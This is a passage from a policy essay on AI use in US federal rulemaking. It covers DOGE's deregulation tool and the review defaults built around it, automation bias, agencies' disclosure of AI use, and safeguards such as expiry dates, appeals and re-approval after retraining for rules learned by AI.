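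| Deleting a section | Keep it | About three or four sentences |

A reviewer can accept 100 proposed deletions without writing anything, but has to write about 90 to 120 sentences to save 30 of those sections. Beck and colleagues' participants accepted more errors when objecting took extra work, so this spreadsheet would probably produce more deletions than a neutral one. Lawyers who know their field may resist this effect better than people paid to check carbon figures, but they also have more sections to get through.

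One defence of this arrangement is that any review needs a default, and a government elected to cut regulation may reasonably ask officials to justify the rules they want to keep. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that AI is well suited to searching a huge body of rules for duplication and departures from statute, so that staff know where to focus. That is a good use of AI, but it doesn't require making disagreement more work than agreement. DOGE could have asked for the same three sentences whichever way the reviewer decided.

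The tool also crosses Zamboni's line. One of its criteria, whether a statute requires a regulation, is largely a question of legal knowledge. Others include whether a rule's costs "appear to outweigh public benefits" and whether the rule impedes innovation, which the documents describe as matters of high-level policy. A model that answers these questions is proposing a political judgment, and a reviewer who clicks "agree" adopts it without having to give a reason.

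The other weakness is that reviewers have little time. DOGE claimed that the tool would save 93 percent of the hours and let an agency finish its deregulation plan in a few weeks. Goodwin and Salem (2026) report in *FAR from the APA* that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations. If ten reviewers each spent 20 hours a week for three weeks on a thousand sections, each section would get 36 minutes. That is enough time to read the section and the tool's finding, but hardly enough to check the statute and the court decisions behind it.

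FedScoop reported that DOGE estimated it would take 2.4 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments, which is less than a tenth of a second for each. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's estimate of how long the existing process took was "wildly incorrect", since such reviews often took weeks.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, sensibly argues that agencies should use AI only as fast as their staff can properly review the results, and not at all where checking an answer takes as much effort as working it out. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but can't easily check an AI-generated claim that it is consistent with all of them. On this principle, the 20-minute draft saves far less time than it seems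 to, because staff still have to take the time to review it properly.

It isn't clear how much of this has become law. FedScoop could not establish whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on SweetREX's advice. Goodwin and Salem cite a report that the tool wrote all the deregulatory rules at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### What outsiders can find out

Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but HUD's inventory doesn't list SweetREX. Inventories also don't show which tools contributed to which rules. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that readers may not be able to detect it. People who want to challenge an AI-written rule therefore don't know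 which one to challenge. Courts also tend to presume that officials have done their work properly. Dooling thinks this presumption made more sense when people could assume that agencies wrote their own rules.

In August 2026, the National Archives advised agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Agencies have to decide case by case what to keep, so some of the evidence, such as prompts and rejected drafts, could also be lost.

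In an earlier article, *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggested pressing for disclosure through public comments on proposed rules. Anyone can submit a comment asking whether the agency used AI, which product and prompts it used, what the AI produced, and how staff checked the output. Governing for Impact did this for a proposed rule on federal employment. Ascher believes agencies must at least give a reasoned reply to comments that make a legal case for disclosure, though it isn't settled that the law requires them to disclose every use.

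Agencies have their own reasons to be careful, since courts can strike down a rule if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider. Judges hesitate to ask what officials were thinking, so they look at the process behind the decision. Goodwin and Salem point out that if a model relied on an improper factor, so did the agency, without knowing it. SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini, and the government usually buys such products under rules for ordinary commercial goods, which make it hard to demand details of how the company trained them. Goodwin and Salem propose that agencies negotiate for those details through a slower purchasing process.

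Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, warned that heavy use of AI could backfire on the administration by inviting closer scrutiny from judges, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore encourage careful review more than a requirement to keep a human in the loop does. But the threat works only if somebody knows that AI was involved and can afford to sue, and even then a court will check whether the rule is legal rather than whether it is popular.

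### Elections and comments in place of a vote

Agency rules are connected to majority preference through presidential and congressional elections and through public comment. The public does not vote on the rules themselves.

A president who won after promising fewer regulations can fairly claim some public support for cutting them. But voters chose a whole package of policies, and a majority can prefer a package while opposing most of what is in it, a result known as Ostrogorski's paradox. So the election is weak evidence that most people want to delete any particular housing rule. It is even weaker evidence when a model picks the rules, because nobody named them during the campaign.

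Comments let people respond to a specific rule, but they aren't votes. Commenters are self-selected, and a campaign can generate thousands of identical comments. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, agencies largely settle a rule before they invite comments, and interest groups then comment mainly to preserve their arguments for a lawsuit.

AI could make this link stronger or weaker. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposal, and the Department of Transportation has one that sorts comments by topic and sentiment. If such tools bring a neglected objection to an official's attention, commenters gain influence. But a count of supporters and opponents is not a referendum,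 though it looks like one, and officials could use it to dismiss a good argument that only one person made.

Officials could also use a model to filter out comments they dislike. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights gave Government Executive the example of telling a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters each, whether humanities grants fell under the diversity programmes they wanted to cut. Agencies can check the accuracy of a summary made in good faith more easily than outsiders can detect deliberate filtering. Ascher suggests running the tool on comments from past rules and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis at the time.

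For an important rule, an agency could also ask 1,000 randomly chosen people to choose between the proposal and one alternative. The result would be within about 3 percentage points of a national vote 19 times out of 20. It wouldn't be binding, but it would measure majority preference on the rule, which elections and public comments don't.

### Control after adoption

Even a careful approver can't foresee everything a rule will do, so control has to continue once it is in force. Governments have long experience of this with ordinary laws. Learned rules have so far been tested mostly in experiments, and for them nearly all the same safeguards are still proposals:

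| Safeguard | Where it has been tried | What it would mean for a learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Published measures of success | Forecasts of costs and benefits for major US regulations | Targets that members set before the rule starts |
| Expiry date | Many statutes | A vote to renew, with a tolerable rule to fall back on |
| Appeal | Welfare and other benefits | A person who can change a household's payment |
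| Repeal | Legislatures and agencies | A return to an older rule that still works |
| Fresh approval after retraining | Some medical devices that use AI | A new vote when payments change by more than a set amount |

**Measures of success** are useful only if people choose them in advance. The cooperative might decide that the rule has failed if total investment falls, or if more than ten households lose over a fifth of their income from the fund. The developer shouldn't choose these measures, and at least one should track something the system wasn't trained to maximise, because a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law).

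An **expiry date** moves the burden to the people who want to keep a rule. The US ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons", which Congress passed in 1994 for ten years, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. An expiry date still requires a tolerable rule to fall back on, and it helps little if too many rules expire together. Someone who has to consider 200 renewals in a month, like a reviewer with a thousand sections, has too little time to examine each one.

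An **appeal** lets a person raise something the rule doesn't take into account, such as the funeral that stopped a household from investing. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that people on welfare have a right to a hearing before the state cuts off their payments. The European Union's data protection law lets people contest certain decisions that a computer makes alone. But an appeal corrects one case and leaves the rule in place, so if 40 households win appeals on the same grounds, the cooperative should change the rule.

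The people who hear appeals are also susceptible to automation bias. They could write down their own decision before seeing the system's, which would make it harder to defer to the system without noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions slow, deliberate thinking as a promising remedy.

Repeal is often slow. Government Executive (2025) reports that US officials generally have to write a new regulation to overturn an old one, which typically takes a year. AI could shorten this process, which would help people escape a bad rule but also help a government abolish a good one before anyone had organised to defend it.

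A learned rule may be hard to drop in practice because nobody remembers how to do without it. After five years, the cooperative might have no working copy of its old formula and no treasurer who had ever used it. Calo has a similar worry about legislatures, where lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. The households could guard against forgetting the old formula by using it to calculate one month's payments each year.

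The safeguard for retraining has the least precedent in lawmaking, because a learned rule can change whenever the developer retrains it on new data, while a statute stays the same until somebody amends it. In the HCMD-zero experiments, the payout to a rich player who contributed nothing fell by about two-thirds between the fourth version of the rule and the seventh. A group's approval of the fourth version would not have covered that cut.

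The closest working model is the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices that use machine learning. The agency can approve a plan for future updates along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without asking again, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

The cooperative could do the same by keeping a list of 50 invented households and calculating their payments under every new version. If no payment changed by more than 2 percent, the developer could install the update without a vote. The comparison should always be with the last version that the members approved. If each monthly update were compared only with the previous one, a household could lose 2 percent twelve times in a row and end the year with about 22 percent less, without a vote.
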